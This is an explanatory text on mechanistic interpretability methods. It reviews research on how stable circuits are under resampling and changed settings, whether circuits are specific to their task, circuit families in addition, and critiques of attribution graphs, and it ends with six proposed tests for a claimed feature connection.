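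### Repeating the search on new data

Even a real connection may appear in a circuit only because of the examples the researchers happened to use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the data or settings change. They used edge attribution patching and its variants on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. The tasks were choosing the right name, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of dates with a later year.

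For the names task in GPT-2 Small, they first patched every edge exactly on every input. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, but for the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They conclude that finding a stable circuit from a limited sample is precarious.

An edge's average effect can be accurate even when the effect varies between inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But even small errors can change which edges near the cut-off are included in the circuit. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects vary independently, the weaker edge would have the higher average in about a quarter of samples of 100 inputs. When many edges have similar scores near the cut-off,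 a different sample can change the circuit considerably.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping. They made 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its inputs with replacement, then found a circuit for each new dataset. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They did the same for newly generated datasets and for paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

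| Source of variation | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled inputs | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges if their index is 0.56, and about 89% if it is 0.8. The circuits are far from arbitrary, but a reader should expect more than a quarter of the edges in a published circuit to be missing from a resampled one. For GPT-2 Small, the resampled circuits sometimes fell into separate groups, as if the search were alternating between different solutions. The Llama circuits varied more.

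Oddly, resampling disturbed the circuits more than new data did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But a newly generated dataset has sampling noise too, so a difference in the datasets' size or variety seems at least as likely an explanation. The figures for paraphrases also leave out the agreement task.

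Changing the settings had larger effects. On the dates task in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical of them, which had 28 edges. One configuration combined scores by their median instead of their sum and replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of a mean. Its circuit had 10 edges and shared only three with the typical circuit, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size exaggerates the disagreement a little, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19, so the error gave no reason to prefer either.

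The names task gave similarly low overlaps, but it is weaker evidence. All seven circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Poor circuits can differ in many ways, so their instability doesn't show that a good circuit would be unstable too. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it could be low even if the strong edges are stable and only the weak ones change, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

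### Consistent across examples, or specific to a task

None of those circuits were made of learned features. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether they matter more for that task than for others. They compared three kinds of unit: whole components (heads and MLP blocks), individual MLP neurons, and, in one model, SAE features. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and two sets of school science questions. The five models had 2 to 4 billion parameters.

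For each of 1,000 examples per task, researchers kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of its lists. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's list that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost when they set the circuit to zero with the accuracy lost when they did the same to the other tasks' circuits.

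These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B, with the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy:

| Unit | Units in the task's circuit | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | About 23 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Circuits of whole components are found consistently but are not specific to their task. Ablating the circuit for addition harms addition no more than ablating the circuit for science questions does. Much of this is because the circuits include nearly every MLP block. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a typical addition problem contained nearly 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and almost no heads. A search that selects nearly every MLP block for every task is bound to be consistent. It also leaves only about two MLP blocks for a random control of the same type, so the comparison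 with random ablation is weak for this model.

Ablating a circuit of neurons or features damages its own task much more than ablating a circuit of components does, but few of the same neurons or features recur from one example to the next. This is partly because the 10% rule selects about 24,000 neurons per example, most of which probably matter little. But neurons were also far less consistent than components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%. When they used an SAE with four times as many features, consistency stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on a third, addition, so feature splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause.

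The names task shows why averaging can miss important features. Removing all 256 features in its circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. Some of the extra damage may have occurred because the second ablation removed many more features, roughly 1,000 or more per example. Their explanation is still plausible, since a feature for "Mary" can't help with a sentence about John and Anna. An average over many names would therefore rank the template features above the ones that produce the answer.

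Component circuits differed more between attribution methods than between tasks. The circuits that integrated gradients and relevance patching found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Addition and science questions share most of their components, but they are unlikely to share an algorithm in any useful sense. This weakens an argument common in earlier research, that a model solves two tasks with one algorithm because it uses many of the same heads for both. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. These components may simply be necessary for processing any text. Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that models reuse general operations,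 which would make the shared part of the circuits worth studying. Overlap alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so a claim of a shared algorithm needs a comparison with unrelated tasks.

### When a different circuit is a real difference

A circuit can also change with the data because the model really does handle some inputs differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) looked for this in how Gemma 2 2B does addition. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each group, he scored each of the model's roughly 79,000 edges between components by how much patching it changed performance. He kept all the scores instead of applying a cut-off, and compared the groups by the Spearman correlation between their edge rankings.

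The 64 groups form about five families if two groups count as having the same circuit when their correlation is at least 0.6. One family contains problems with a longer first number, and another contains problems with a longer second number. Since $a + b = b + a$, a model that used this fact could handle both kinds in the same way. Gemma was generally more accurate when the first number was longer, and in some cases swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but fell sharply between some neighbouring groups in different families, such as six plus six digits and six plus seven.

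Sun suggests that unstable circuits may help cause failures to generalise. The match between families and accuracy supports a link, but the same difference between the problems could produce both the separate families and the gap in accuracy. The number of families also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 all the problems form a single family, and near 1 every group is separate. Interpreting a correlation of 0.6 between groups also requires knowing how well two samples of the same group agree, because resampling alone can reorder many edges. A correlation of 0.6 is strong evidence of a different computation if samples of the same group correlate at 0.95, but very weak evidence if they correlate at 0.65.

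Averaging over all 64 groups would hide the distinction. It would probably produce a circuit of the edges common to most additions, and that circuit would not show why the model does worse when the second number is longer.

### Does the graph explain the output?

A graph may not show how the model arrived at its answer, even if every edge in it is real and reappears on new data. David makes this objection in a LessWrong post, after reproducing the method of Marks and colleagues on GPT-2 Small. The project's aim was to explain a few ordinary predictions completely in terms of SAE features.

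The post examines the feature with the highest score for the next token in each of five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". Only two of the five features promoted the model's top prediction, which was a closing bracket in one case and the word "question" in the other. The strongest edges into those two features did not help explain these predictions, because they came from features with no clear meaning and from one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features appeared in both graphs. This overlap between two unrelated predictions suggests the same lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found in larger components.

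David argues that each node and edge should add to the explanation, and that if the last feature before the output explains nothing, the features leading to it can't either. This is too strict, because several features together can favour a word that none of them promotes most on its own. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that follow "Michael". That explains part of the prediction, and features for basketball could explain the rest. The sample is also small, with five prompts and one top feature for each. David's complaint about the incoming edges is stronger, since the purpose of building a graph is to trace causes back through the network.

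The post exempts cross-layer transcoders, citing Ameisen and colleagues' account of two-digit addition, and concludes that features spanning several layers make the difference. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two projects also differ in model, task and method. Addition is also unusually favourable, since researchers can plot a feature's activation on every possible problem. Even there, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text. For example, they thought a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it was actually a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In most domains, researchers have no complete plot to correct such mistakes.

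Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses that interventions must confirm. A typical hypothesis is that feature A activates feature B, which makes a certain word more likely. On this view, a graph doesn't have to be a finished explanation, as long as it leads researchers to claims they can test. This reasonably answers the objection that a graph may be false, but it answers David's objection less well, because an intervention can confirm an edge between two features that nobody understands.

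The reply also depends on tests that the hypothesis could fail. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own tests as very coarse. They usually changed several features at once and checked only the direction of the effects. A graph implies much more, since it gives a number for every pair of features. Their simplified diagrams are even harder to test as complete accounts, because they leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. The researchers therefore don't measure whether the features in a diagram are enough to produce the answer.

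### Tests for a claimed connection

Suppose a researcher claims that a feature for plural subjects drives a feature that promotes plural verbs. The edge contributes 2 to the second feature's preactivation, which is 3. The results above suggest six tests:

1. **Predict the size of the effect before intervening.** Ablating the first feature in the original model should lower the preactivation to about 1. A prediction that it will merely fall is too easy to satisfy. The researcher should also choose the layers and the strength of the intervention in advance.
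2. **Follow the effect beyond the target.** With attention frozen, the direct edge can hardly fail. The preference for "are" over "is" should fall as well, and it should still fall when attention and normalisation are free to respond.
3. **Ablate comparable features.** These should be about as active and in the same layer, and some should come from the circuit for another task. If they reduce the preference for "are" just as much, the effect isn't specific.
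4. **Repeat the whole search.** An edge that appears in 95 of 100 resampled circuits is better supported than one that appears in 55, though a single circuit could easily include both. The edge should also survive a change of attribution method or threshold, or the researcher should report that it doesn't.
5. **Separate the source from whatever usually accompanies it.** In "The parents near the cars", both nouns are plural, so a feature that detects any plural noun would pass as one that detects the subject. "The parent near the cars" tells them apart, and can also expose a transcoder that relies on the wrong variable.
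6. **Look for a backup before rejecting the edge.** If ablating the source does nothing, the researcher should ablate it together with other features that promote plural verbs. A larger effect from removing them together than from removing the others alone would show that the source does contribute.
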